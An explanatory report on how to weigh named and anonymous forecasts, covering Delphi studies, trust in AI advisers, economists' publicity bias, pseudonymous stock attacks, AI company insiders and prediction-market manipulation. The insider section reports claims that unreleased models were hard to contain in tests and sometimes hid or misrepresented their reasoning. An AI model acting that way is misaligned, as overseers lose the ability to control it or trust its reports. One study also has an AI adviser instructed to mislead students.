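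Dalkey compared discussion with anonymous questionnaires by giving 20 almanac questions to two groups of five graduate students. Each group used each method for half of the questions. The questionnaire produced the more accurate answer 13 times and discussion seven times, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, 23 people revised their answers after anonymous feedback, which made the group's median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. They then discussed the questions in small groups and revised again, which made the median more accurate on nine questions and less accurate on eight.

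An experiment by Campbell, which Dalkey also describes, came closer to real forecasting. Graduate students made short-term predictions of 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups did better on 13 of them, and groups free to use any method did better on two. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because indicators of the same economy tend to move together and so amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

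Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They also beat plain averages of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. The advantage over plain averages must come from seeing the group's answers and having a chance to revise, not from anonymity, because people who answer separately don't know who said what either.

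Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, put 227 students into 44 small groups to estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | How members interacted | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous estimates and comments | 5.62 |
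| Nominal groups | Open discussion, with private estimates before and after | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | Anonymous trading with play money | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meetings | Open discussion and an agreed answer | 7.21 |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but the market traders, who were as anonymous as the Delphi participants, did barely better than people in ordinary meetings. Graefe and Armstrong suggest that the traders were held back because they could not give reasons. The student groups also had no bosses, so there was little status pressure for anonymity to remove. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse in a real hierarchy.

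These experiments measure accuracy, but mostly on facts that someone could have looked up. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems, which are closer to AI risk. Markets and Delphi did equally well, but both methods normally hide forecasters' names, so the result can't show whether anonymity helps.

Delphi differs from a meeting in several ways besides anonymity. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) changed only whether names were visible. At a 2022 conference on AI research, they randomly divided papers and reviewers into two halves. Reviewers discussing a paper could see one another's names in one half but not in the other. Final decisions were closer to senior reviewers' scores when names were visible (*p* = 0.04). Junior reviewers posted about equally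 often in both halves, so visible names did not seem to silence them.

This trial measures influence, but it can't show whether the extra deference made decisions better or worse, because a paper has no correct score. Hiding names would throw away useful information if senior people were more accurate, but advanced degrees had almost no relation to accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's data, which suggests that the loss may be small. The panel's anonymity therefore gives the official no reason to discount its 15% estimate, and a modest reason to prefer it to a number that the same experts agreed on in a meeting.

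She should ask who ran the panel, because participants who never meet depend on the facilitator to pass on important information. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, notes that a good facilitator can make a Delphi exercise much more likely to succeed. A careless or biased one could presumably do a lot of damage by choosing which comments everyone sees.

### What makes listeners trust a source

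Listeners respond to signs of expertise, but how strongly they respond depends on the setting. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. They found advice in the style of an online community easier to read than AI advice, but judged it less knowledgeable and trusted it no more. The study did not test whether the more trusted advice led to better results.

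In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation, and revised their forecast. On average, they gave the recommendation a weight of 0.55 when it came from a human expert or a personal AI assistant, and 0.65 when it came from an enterprise AI system. The 95% intervals were wide, at 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert and 0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise system, so the experiment doesn't show that people preferred either. If the expert's errors were unrelated to the participants' own, a weight of 0.55 was reasonable for an expert who was slightly more accurate than they were, with about four fifths of their error variance, and too low for one who was much more accurate.

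People also give more weight to advisers they believe are accurate, though the relationship can be weak. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) judged from photographs whether people were over 21, with help from an AI system. They gave the AI only about three percentage points more weight for every ten points of accuracy they attributed to it. Participants who were more confident in their own first judgments gave the AI less weight.

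Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether a track record corrects misplaced trust. Students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them by text with an adviser, an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right for some students, always wrong for others, and right half the time for the rest. On the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer. In the first two experiments, the students' instructions called it only "an advisor", so they had an unidentified source with a short track record.

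When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 95% of them on the fifth question, and the one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, where students never saw the answers, the figures were 90% and 89%. Students had been unsure about the fifth question, which made them easier to persuade.

A third experiment, with 420 students, ended with a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, either in a conversation or in a one-line hint. These are the shares of students who ended up choosing it:

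| Condition | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, true answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, true answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, true answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, true answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

When the students did not see the true answers, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Seeing the answers protected students from the bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to a single false claim from the good one. Someone who builds a good forecasting record to mislead people later would exploit the same kind of trust.

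Four questions were enough only because the advisers were either always right or always wrong, unlike real forecasters. Even then, the students had trouble working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had told the adviser to mislead them.

In a fourth experiment, where students again saw the true answers, AI advisers persuaded 83% and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants rather than experts, so this result is consistent with the study of financial advice. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly correlated with success.

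People can sometimes recognise a bad adviser without seeing the correct answers. Jones and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants estimated the dates of historical events and discounted poor advisers. An adviser who guesses 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution, for instance, obviously knows little about it. Other experiments found that people trust advisers who confidently agree with them. That works for people who are usually right themselves, but nobody yet knows whose views on AI risk are right, so there it mostly means trusting people who share one's opinion.

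Like the students who never saw the answers, the official can't yet check forecasts of the $100 billion cyberattack against the outcome, which won't be known for years. Until then, a fluent argument from a bad forecaster may persuade her as easily as one from a good forecaster. She can look up how the pseudonymous account's earlier forecasts turned out, preferably before she reads its reasons. The unnamed insider has no earlier forecasts that she can check, so if the quotation in the news story sounds convincing, she can't tell whether the insider is well informed or just persuasive.

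## Named and unnamed forecasters in economics, finance and AI companies

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, who have little to lose by being wrong, economists, stock commentators and AI company employees have careers and money at stake. In each of these groups, some people publish under their names and others don't. But nobody randomly assigned them to be named or unnamed, so the two usually differ in other ways that could explain why one does better.

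### Economists who want to be noticed

The average of economists' published forecasts is publicly available and more accurate than nearly any individual economist's forecasts. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum asked why so many economists still publish forecasts that differ from it. They argue that employers pay forecasters for publicity as well as accuracy.

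Suppose ten economists all believe that next year's growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 10% chance of being 4%. Press coverage is split equally among those whose forecast is right. If coverage is all that their employers value, six will forecast 2%, three 3% and one 4%. Each then expects a tenth of the coverage, and nobody gains by switching. Readers would see disagreement among ten experts who all believe the same thing.

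Laster and colleagues tested this idea on *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that prints each firm's forecast beside its name and holds an annual dinner for the winner. They used 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of US economic growth, made by 129 firms between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from press attention, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning. The independents also had the largest errors. The type of employer explained about a tenth of the variation in how far forecasts were from the average, but almost none in whether they were too high or too low.

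The newsletter named every firm, so this result concerns how much a forecaster gains from being noticed and can't show what would happen if the forecasts were anonymous. Independent forecasters may also use different methods from corporate economists, and people with unusual views may be more likely to set up on their own.

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more extreme and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes an earlier version of the work, which used *Business Week*'s annual survey from 1971 to 1992, with 118 economists and 15 economic models. For every ten years of experience, forecasters moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the average growth forecast, a large shift when growth is often 2% or 3%. Economists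 who stayed with one employer changed little, but 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names became much more extreme. Age may matter mainly because older economists are more likely to own a business that needs clients.

Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, checked Lamont's results by repeating the analysis on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey, which publishes forecasts without names. His results contradicted Lamont's, and he attributed the conflict to a difference in how the two surveys work.

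Other surveys don't fit well with hidden names as the explanation. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied a *Wall Street Journal* panel whose members are published with their names and employers. Independents were again more extreme, but economists did not become more extreme with age. Mitchell and Pearce also cite Pons-Novell's 2003 study of the Livingston survey, which doesn't name its members and shows the same pattern. In the table below, a dash means these studies give no clear result.

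| Survey | Names published? | More extreme where publicity pays? | More extreme with age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blue Chip* | Yes, of firms | Yes | – |
| *Business Week* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Livingston | No | Yes | No |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | No | – | No |

The employer effect appears in the Livingston survey, which doesn't publish forecasters' names. This is evidence against the idea that public names cause economists to exaggerate. The age effect is missing from both surveys that don't publish names, but also from one that does. The surveys also cover different variables and periods, so an effect may be missing from one of them for reasons unrelated to naming.

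Naming forecasters didn't guarantee accuracy either. Most of the *Wall Street Journal* economists did worse than someone who assumed that interest rates and the dollar-yen exchange rate would stay where they were. These are hard to predict, but the economists should have been able to match that simple rule.

### When an anonymous survey collects public forecasts

The Philadelphia survey gives each forecaster a code number that lasts from one survey to the next, so it is pseudonymous by the definition used here. The organisers know who the members are and usually keep those whose long-term accuracy is satisfactory. Marinovic and colleagues quote the economist Dean Croushore, who explains that this design lets people give an extreme forecast they believe in without fear of the consequences. He adds that forecasters also can't claim credit for good forecasts, and that some economists expect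 this to make them less accurate.

In the *Business Week* data, Marinovic and colleagues estimate that forecasters gave their own evidence about twice as much weight as accuracy would justify, 0.27 instead of 0.13. If a public audience causes this, forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey should be closer together, but they were even more spread out. Clements (2015), in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, also found that forecasters in the Philadelphia survey exaggerated their differences, except in their shortest-term forecasts, where they moved towards the consensus.

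The most likely explanation is that members send the anonymous survey the same numbers they give everyone else. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) reports that when the European Central Bank asked the members of its own anonymous survey about this, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted their latest available forecast instead of preparing a new one. Any distortion meant for clients or the press therefore ends up in the anonymous survey too.

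Gemmi and Valchev tested for such distortion by looking at how forecasters respond to public news. Suppose a forecaster predicted 2% growth last quarter, and the survey then published an average forecast of 3%. An honest forecaster should move up by the right amount, so that the gap between 2% and 3% doesn't predict the error in the new forecast. In the Philadelphia survey, the gap did predict the error. Forecasters moved too little towards the published average and relied too heavily on their own evidence, as people would if they wanted to stand out.

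The same test on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts found almost no distortion, except in forecasts of government spending. Fed staff prepare these forecasts for policymakers, and the public doesn't see them for five years, so the staff have little publicity to gain. But the internal forecasts also differ from the survey forecasts in other ways. They come from one institution with a large staff, while each survey forecast comes from one firm and may contain mistakes or odd entries. When Gemmi and Valchev cleaned the survey data more strictly, the evidence that forecasters overreacted to news in general became much weaker, but the evidence that they gave public news too little weight remained.

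Their model implies that economists' real beliefs are 20% to 80% less spread out than their published forecasts, and that this exaggeration makes the average forecast more precise, as the theory of contests predicted. An official who measures uncertainty by how much forecasters disagree could therefore underestimate what experts know, even though the average forecast is useful to her.

This weakens the argument that the named AI panel's 15% deserves trust because its members answered privately. A panellist who has already published an estimate of AI risk may have submitted it again. The organiser could ask members whether they prepared a fresh forecast, as the European Central Bank did, and report the answers for the group as a whole.

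### Central bankers on the record

The Fed's rate-setting committee allows a comparison of the same institution before and after its members knew that transcripts of their meetings would be published. Before 1993, members generally believed that staff erased the meeting recordings after writing the minutes. They then learned that transcripts existed, and the Fed began publishing them with a delay of about five years.

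In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software to measure what members talked about before and after the change. They compared newer members with experienced ones, expecting newcomers to respond more because they had a greater need to build a reputation. When discussing the economy, newcomers began to cite more data and cover more subjects, which suggests that they prepared harder. When the committee turned to policy, they engaged in less back-and-forth debate and kept closer to the chairman's topics. The researchers also measured whose subjects other members later took up, and the results suggested that the better preparation mattered more than the conformity.

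The members always knew who was speaking, so the study is about the effect of a wider audience, not of hiding names within a group. Anything else that affected newcomers and veterans differently after 1993 could also have contributed. The study measures speech and influence, which may not track the quality of forecasts or decisions. It is still better evidence than most of the survey comparisons, because it doesn't rely on economists who chose one kind of outlet over another.

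### Pseudonymous attacks on companies

Distorting a forecast mostly gets a forecaster attention in economic surveys, but in the stock market it can make them money within days. An investor can bet that a company's shares will fall, publish an article attacking the company, and profit if other investors believe it.

Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, examined 1,720 pseudonymous articles attacking mid-sized and large companies, published between 2010 and 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors post their own research. Share prices fell after the attacks and then recovered sharply, and Mitts estimates the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion. That averages about $12 million per article, less than 1% of the value of a $2 billion company, so a typical attack had a modest effect.

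Mitts argues that the writers were manipulating prices and that pseudonyms let them keep doing it. According to Mitts, when investors realise that an author has been spreading baseless rumours, the author switches to a new pseudonym and starts again. This tactic, known as whitewashing, seems to have worked because investors trusted new names before they had built a track record.

A share price could also fall and recover if honest writers used provocative language and investors overreacted. In an appendix, Mitts replies that this would not explain why someone had bought put options, which gain value when the price falls, before the articles appeared. But an honest writer who has found a real problem at a company might buy put options too. The purchases show that someone had a financial stake, but not that the article was false.

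According to *Short and Distort* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier draft, the full data set had 2,900 articles, and Mitts matched pseudonymous attacks with similar ones published under real names. Matching can only account for what a researcher can measure. People with weak evidence have a reason to hide their names, and so do people with strong evidence who fear a lawsuit from the company. If the pseudonymous group contains both, its average result is a poor guide to any one author.

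Short sellers dispute Mitts's reading of the data, and he has interests of his own. Institutional Investor's *A Top Prosecutor, a Short Seller’s Confession, and a Columbia Professor* reports that the property company Farmland Partners hired him a few months after the paper first appeared. Within a year, at least two other companies in disputes with short sellers had hired him. The Japan Times (2022) reports that Mitts defended his research and said he wanted to be objective. Readers can take these interests into account only because he published under his own name.

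Other work has found useful information in unnamed sources. In *Wisdom of Crowds*, Chen, De, Hu and Hwang (2014) found that opinions in Seeking Alpha articles and reader comments predicted later stock returns and earnings surprises. They pooled writers who used real names with writers who didn't, so the result doesn't show which group supplied the useful information. Bagnoli, Beneish and Watts (1999) made a more direct comparison in *Whisper Forecasts of Quarterly Earnings per Share*. They found that unofficial earnings forecasts circulating among investors in the mid-1990s were, on average, more accurate than the published forecasts of professional analysts. The analysts needed to stay on good terms with the companies they covered, while the unnamed sources may not have needed to. But the unofficial forecasts tended to cover companies that attracted a lot of attention, so they might have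 been less accurate for other companies.

An earnings forecast can be checked within weeks, when the company reports its results. Someone attacking a company can profit before anyone establishes what is true. The thirty new accounts forecasting a cyberattack are closer to the second case, because a company selling security software could win its contract years before the question resolves.

A website can limit the harm done by pseudonymous authors without publishing their names. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes sites such as Seeking Alpha as gatekeepers, because they control the link between a pseudonym and its owner and stop impostors from taking over an account. They are therefore well placed to stop whitewashing, in which an author drops a discredited pseudonym and starts again under a new one. They could also require all authors to disclose their trades.

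### Unnamed insiders at AI companies

AI company employees may know things that outside forecasters could not find out, and they often have strong reasons to keep quiet. On 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest models. The article relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain in internal tests. The most advanced models, they added, sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

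Confidentiality agreements may forbid employees to describe unreleased models. Many employees also own shares or options in their company, so a public warning could reduce their wealth. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose equity they had earned if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after the news site Vox reported them. Employees who speak out may also lose their jobs or their standing with future employers. Anonymity removes much of this risk, so it can bring out information the public would otherwise never see.

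It also makes it hard to tell how common a view is. Suppose only 10% of staff think the strongest models are too dangerous to release, but they are twenty times as likely as their colleagues to talk to a reporter. About seven in ten sources would then hold that view. Having many sources doesn't fix this, because readers still don't know how many people stayed silent.

The sources may not be independent either. People on the same team see the same test results and discuss them, so two dozen sources may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Mills also spoke to people outside the companies, and someone "familiar with the internal debates" may have run the test in question or heard about it from a friend. A reporter who hears the same rumour from three people can mistake it for three separate confirmations.

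Rivalry can also shape what insiders say. Employees who lost an argument about a release might hope that press coverage will reopen it, and people at one company might benefit from doubts about another. Mills reports that several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. That could be an accurate warning, a workplace grievance, or both, and a reader who doesn't know the speaker's position can't tell which.

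Statements from named people offer a partial check on anonymous claims. Mills notes that Anthropic's alignment lead, who runs its work on keeping models under control, wrote in September that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". He said this publicly under his own name, despite the pressures on employees. In their replies, OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost to itself. Neither company disputed that some staff are worried. However, a company may want to sound cautious whether or not its employees are right, so the replies are better evidence that the debate exists than of any particular level of danger.

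Mills's sources mostly described worries without giving dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them later. The official's unnamed insider gave a probability of 50%, but inside knowledge covers only part of what that estimate depends on. An engineer may know that a model can break into a well-defended network. But whether an attack causes more than $100 billion in damage by the end of 2030 also depends on who gets access to such a model, how quickly defenders respond and how the losses are counted. An AI company employee may know no more about those things than the pseudonymous forecaster.

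### What an intermediary can check

A journalist can check that an unnamed source works where they claim to and is senior enough to know what they describe. The journalist can also ask whether the source saw an event or heard about it, look at documents, find out whether two sources got their information from the same place, and put the claims to the company. These checks can make an unnamed source nearly as good as a named one for a statement such as "the model escaped from its test environment". They help much less with a forecast, because no document can confirm that the chance of an attack is 50%.

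Readers also depend on what the journalist chooses to pass on. "An employee who took part in the tests" is much more useful to the official than "an employee", and it also helps the official to know what the source stands to gain. An editor may have good reason to leave out details that would identify the source, but leaving them out still weakens the evidence.

A survey body can address the problem of silent employees in ways a journalist can't. It could invite everyone in a defined group, such as all safety researchers at the largest AI companies, accept one answer from each, and publish how many replied. It could give each person a code number, as the Philadelphia Fed does, so that they build a track record. It could also compare the answers of people who own company shares with the answers of those who don't, and publish the difference. Companies might refuse to cooperate. Even a job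 title could identify someone on a small team, so the body would have to publish results only for groups large enough to hide individuals.

Legal protection affects who is willing to speak and to whom. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. The law does not list journalists among the protected recipients.

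Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It can also cover public disclosure, but mainly when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Employees of companies listed on a US stock exchange, now including Anthropic, also have federal protection when they report suspected fraud against shareholders to their managers or the government. All these laws mainly protect people who report wrongdoing or specific dangers. An employee who only thinks that a huge cyberattack is more likely than the public believes may not qualify, and would have even less protection if they told a newspaper.

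If the official works for a federal agency, she can ask the journalist to invite the insider to speak to her directly, since the California law may protect a report to her when it wouldn't protect the same report to the press. She could then ask what the insider saw firsthand and how they got from that to 50%.

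## Manipulation of real prediction platforms

An AI company employee who won't talk to an official or a journalist can still place a bet. If a prediction market exists for the $100 billion cyberattack, its price may reflect information that no named source would give the official. But a company that sells security software can also buy shares to make an attack look more likely than it is. Whether the official can rely on the price depends on how quickly other traders correct the effect of such purchases.

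### How traders correct a false price

The further a manipulator moves a price, the more other traders can earn by moving it back. Suppose shares that pay $1 if the attack happens are trading at 5 cents, and the software company buys them until the price reaches 30 cents. A trader who still thinks the chance of an attack is 5% can now pay 70 cents for a share that pays $1 if it doesn't happen. The trader expects to make 25 cents on each of these shares, and buying them pushes the price of the company's shares back down.

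They will do so only if they notice the change, have money to spare and trust their own judgment over the market's. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, allow for traders who partly learn from the price. In their model, a trader who believed the probability was *π* and sees a price of *p* now believes it is

*λp* + (1 − *λ*)*π*,

where *λ* measures how far the trader defers to the market. If *λ* is 0.2, a trader who started at 5% moves to 10% on seeing a price of 30%, and so has less reason to bet against it. If *λ* is 1, everyone accepts the new price and it never falls.

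Even traders who ignore the price may not have enough money, or be willing to take enough risk, to correct it fully. In a simulated market of eleven traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, the price recovered only about 40% of a five-point push. It recovered more when there were more traders or when their initial beliefs were closer together.

### When a manipulator makes prices more accurate

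Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make a market's prices more accurate. Their manipulator wants the price to be near some target, and the other traders can only guess what the target is. If they expect the manipulator to push the price up by ten points, they subtract ten points, and the expected push has no effect. The part they can't predict works like random trading, and well-informed traders can profit from it. A less predictable manipulator therefore gives traders a stronger financial incentive to research the question, which makes the price more accurate on average.

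*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog, argues that manipulators help because the prospect of them draws informed traders into the market. If everyone else's trades are already fixed, a manipulator who buys more does raise the price. The argument is of limited help to the official, who sees only one price and doesn't know whether the informed traders came. It also assumes that research is worth a trader's time. A week studying polls can teach a trader a lot about next month's election, but a week of research may teach them very little about cyberattacks in 2030.

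Laboratory results depend on how determined the manipulators are. In a 2006 experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter rewarded some traders for high prices. Prices stayed about as accurate as before, because the other traders expected inflated offers and adjusted the prices at which they would trade. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, describes an experiment that added observers who had to estimate an asset's value from its price alone, as an official would. Traders with a stake in those estimates tried to distort prices, but the researchers found no evidence that this made the observers less accurate.

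Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found the opposite when they gave manipulators plenty of money and no goal except manipulation. The manipulators destroyed the market's ability to combine information and misled the people who relied on it. The damage was mainly in completed trades, so outstanding offers to buy and sell may be a better guide than the last price when someone suspects manipulation.

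### Attempts to move election prices

Politicians have long bet on themselves to make their chances look better than they are. In 1999, an email urged members of a small party in Berlin to buy the party's shares on a market that voters might have read as a poll. Other politicians have wanted publicity. Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* describes a candidate for the US Congress who asked visitors to his website to "show your support" by buying his shares on a play-money market. Because his appeal was public, any trader who saw it could discount the result.

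As an experiment, the economists Rhode and Strumpf made random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential race. They also studied attacks on a commercial market in 2004 and on the Wall Street election betting of earlier decades. In each case the price moved at first but soon returned close to its previous level. But Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the Iowa experiment involved only 15 bets on two related markets, too few to detect a modest lasting effect.

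In the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential campaign, one trader on the Irish exchange Intrade supplied about a third of all the money bet there on Mitt Romney, and lost close to $4 million. Romney's price on Intrade stayed above his price on the rival exchange Betfair, although anyone able to trade on both could have profited from the gap. Nobody has established the motive. The trader may have wanted to keep Romney's donors and volunteers hopeful, or may simply have believed that Romney would win. Keeping the price a few points too high on one exchange took millions of dollars, and anyone who compared exchanges could see the difference.

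In 2024, observers again suspected a wealthy buyer of manipulation, this time on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange officially closed to Americans. Four accounts had bet about $30 million on Donald Trump, and Polymarket found that a single French trader controlled them. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he wanted only to make money. Other traders had begun to withdraw their offers when they saw his first account buying, so he opened more accounts to look like several smaller buyers. Blockchain analysts later linked more accounts to him and estimated his total profit at about $85 million.

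This was one person posing as many, but he used the accounts to keep his purchases from moving the price against him, whereas someone sending a false signal wants the price to move. His success is weak evidence that the market was more accurate than the polls, because one election can't show whether 60% was a better forecast than 50%.

### The experiment on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test between December 2023 and April 2024. They used Manifold, a site where users create their own markets and trade a play currency that they could then convert into donations to charity. The researchers randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought enough shares to raise the price by five percentage points in the first group, lowered it by five in the second, and left the third alone. The average gap between the first two groups then shrank as other traders responded:

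| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion was still there after two months, and most of the correction had come in the first week. No bet cost more than about $2, because the researchers excluded markets that would have been more expensive to move. Many of the questions were about AI.

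The markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the bet. Those with more traders than the median reversed 33% of the push within a week, and the rest reversed 17%. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Traders who can look up an outside estimate have less need to learn from the price. The official can give less weight to a price when she can't find a second, independent forecast of the same event.

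Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. When Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, the researchers moved prices in 110 of them by four points each, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the play-money markets, but those in the two groups still differed six days later.

Rasooly and Rozzi think they understated the danger, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts. They also suspect that attempts to move the price very far would fail, since traders would find the new price implausible. A jump from 5% to 30% on the cyberattack question might therefore fade faster than a drift from 5% to 9%, and the drift would also be harder for the official to notice.

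### Fake trading volume

Even if busy markets are harder to manipulate, high recorded volume may not be a good reason for the official to trust a price, because traders can fake it. In wash trading, people buy and sell among accounts they control, or with partners, so that recorded volume rises while nobody's real position changes.

In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for wash trading in Polymarket's complete trading history. They scored each wallet (roughly, an account) on how often it closed out its positions, then repeatedly adjusted the score towards those of the wallets it traded with. Wash traders' scores stay high because they trade mostly with one another. An honest professional also closes positions often, but ends up with a lower score because they trade mostly with people outside such a group.

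By this method, nearly 25% of all volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading, and 14% of the 1.26 million wallets appeared to take part in it. The share of volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and rose again to about 20% by October. Some clusters contained tens of thousands of wallets. In election markets, the all-time share was 17%. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Chaos Labs had attributed about a third of volume in the 2024 presidential market to wash trading.

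*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Across the 600 markets it covers, the median share of volume that was suspicious was 0.97%, and the highest was 22.2%. The two papers measure different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The lower figure counts only trades in which a wallet dealt with itself or two wallets quickly swapped sides. It therefore misses larger networks, and the paper presents it as a minimum. It is also a median, which counts small and large markets equally, whereas Sirolly and colleagues measured a share of total volume. Neither team could check its labels against known cases.

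The likely motive was profit rather than changing anyone's view of an election. Traders expected Polymarket to issue its own cryptocurrency and give more of it to active users, and at the time they could open wallets without identity checks and trade without fees. Wash trades don't have to move the price, but they can harm the official indirectly, because a market with high reported volume may have few real traders to correct a wrong price.

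Polymarket has also dealt with fakery by its own staff, in that case for publicity. According to Prediction News' *Polymarket fires CMO Modabber after internal probe into staged marketing materials* (2026), the company dismissed its marketing chief in October after finding that he had created a fake webpage showing staged profits. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, is investigating.

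### Employees who bet on what they know

The Information reports that markets about AI products have become common on Polymarket and Kalshi, its main American rival. Employees of AI companies often know the outcomes in advance. OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report that Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes. The company hasn't revealed the person's name or trades.

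The data firm Unusual Whales flagged as suspicious 77 positions that 60 wallets had taken since 2023 on questions about OpenAI, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a new wallet bet that he would return, made more than $16,000, and never traded again. These patterns don't prove who owned the wallets. New accounts that bet heavily and lose attract less attention, so a list of suspicious winners will include some people who were just lucky.

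Prosecutors have brought a stronger case against a Google engineer, though it doesn't involve an AI question. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that Michele Spagnuolo, trading on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon", risked about $2.75 million on markets related to Google's internal data and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reports that he allegedly bet on the singer d4vd to be the year's most searched person when the market probability was near zero. ABC57's *Federal prosecutors charge Google engineer for allegedly using insider info* notes that he was the second person charged that year over such trades. The first, a US soldier accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, has pleaded not guilty.

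If the allegations are true, these bets made prices more accurate by moving them towards what was about to happen. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Accuracy does not make the trades legal or fair. An employee who uses confidential data breaks a promise to their employer and takes money from people who could not have known. A bet can also reveal information that should stay secret. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identifies 152 suspicious wallets in Polymarket's military markets, and warns that if speculators can spot insider bets and react in real time, foreign armed forces can too.

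The gain in accuracy may also be small or late. The browser bets made the price more accurate for less than two days, which is no help to someone planning months ahead. Insiders earn most by staying silent until they have bought all the shares they want, so the chance to trade may delay a warning they would otherwise have given. If ordinary traders expect to lose to insiders, some will quit, leaving fewer people to correct false prices.

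The 13 well-informed new wallets look much like the thirty new accounts that gave 30%, which is awkward for the official. But the wallets bet nearly $24,000 each on average, while the thirty accounts risked nothing. The questions also differ. Somebody at OpenAI knew the browser's launch date, but nobody knows whether a $100 billion attack will happen by the end of 2030, so even a large bet on that question can reflect only the bettor's opinion or interests.

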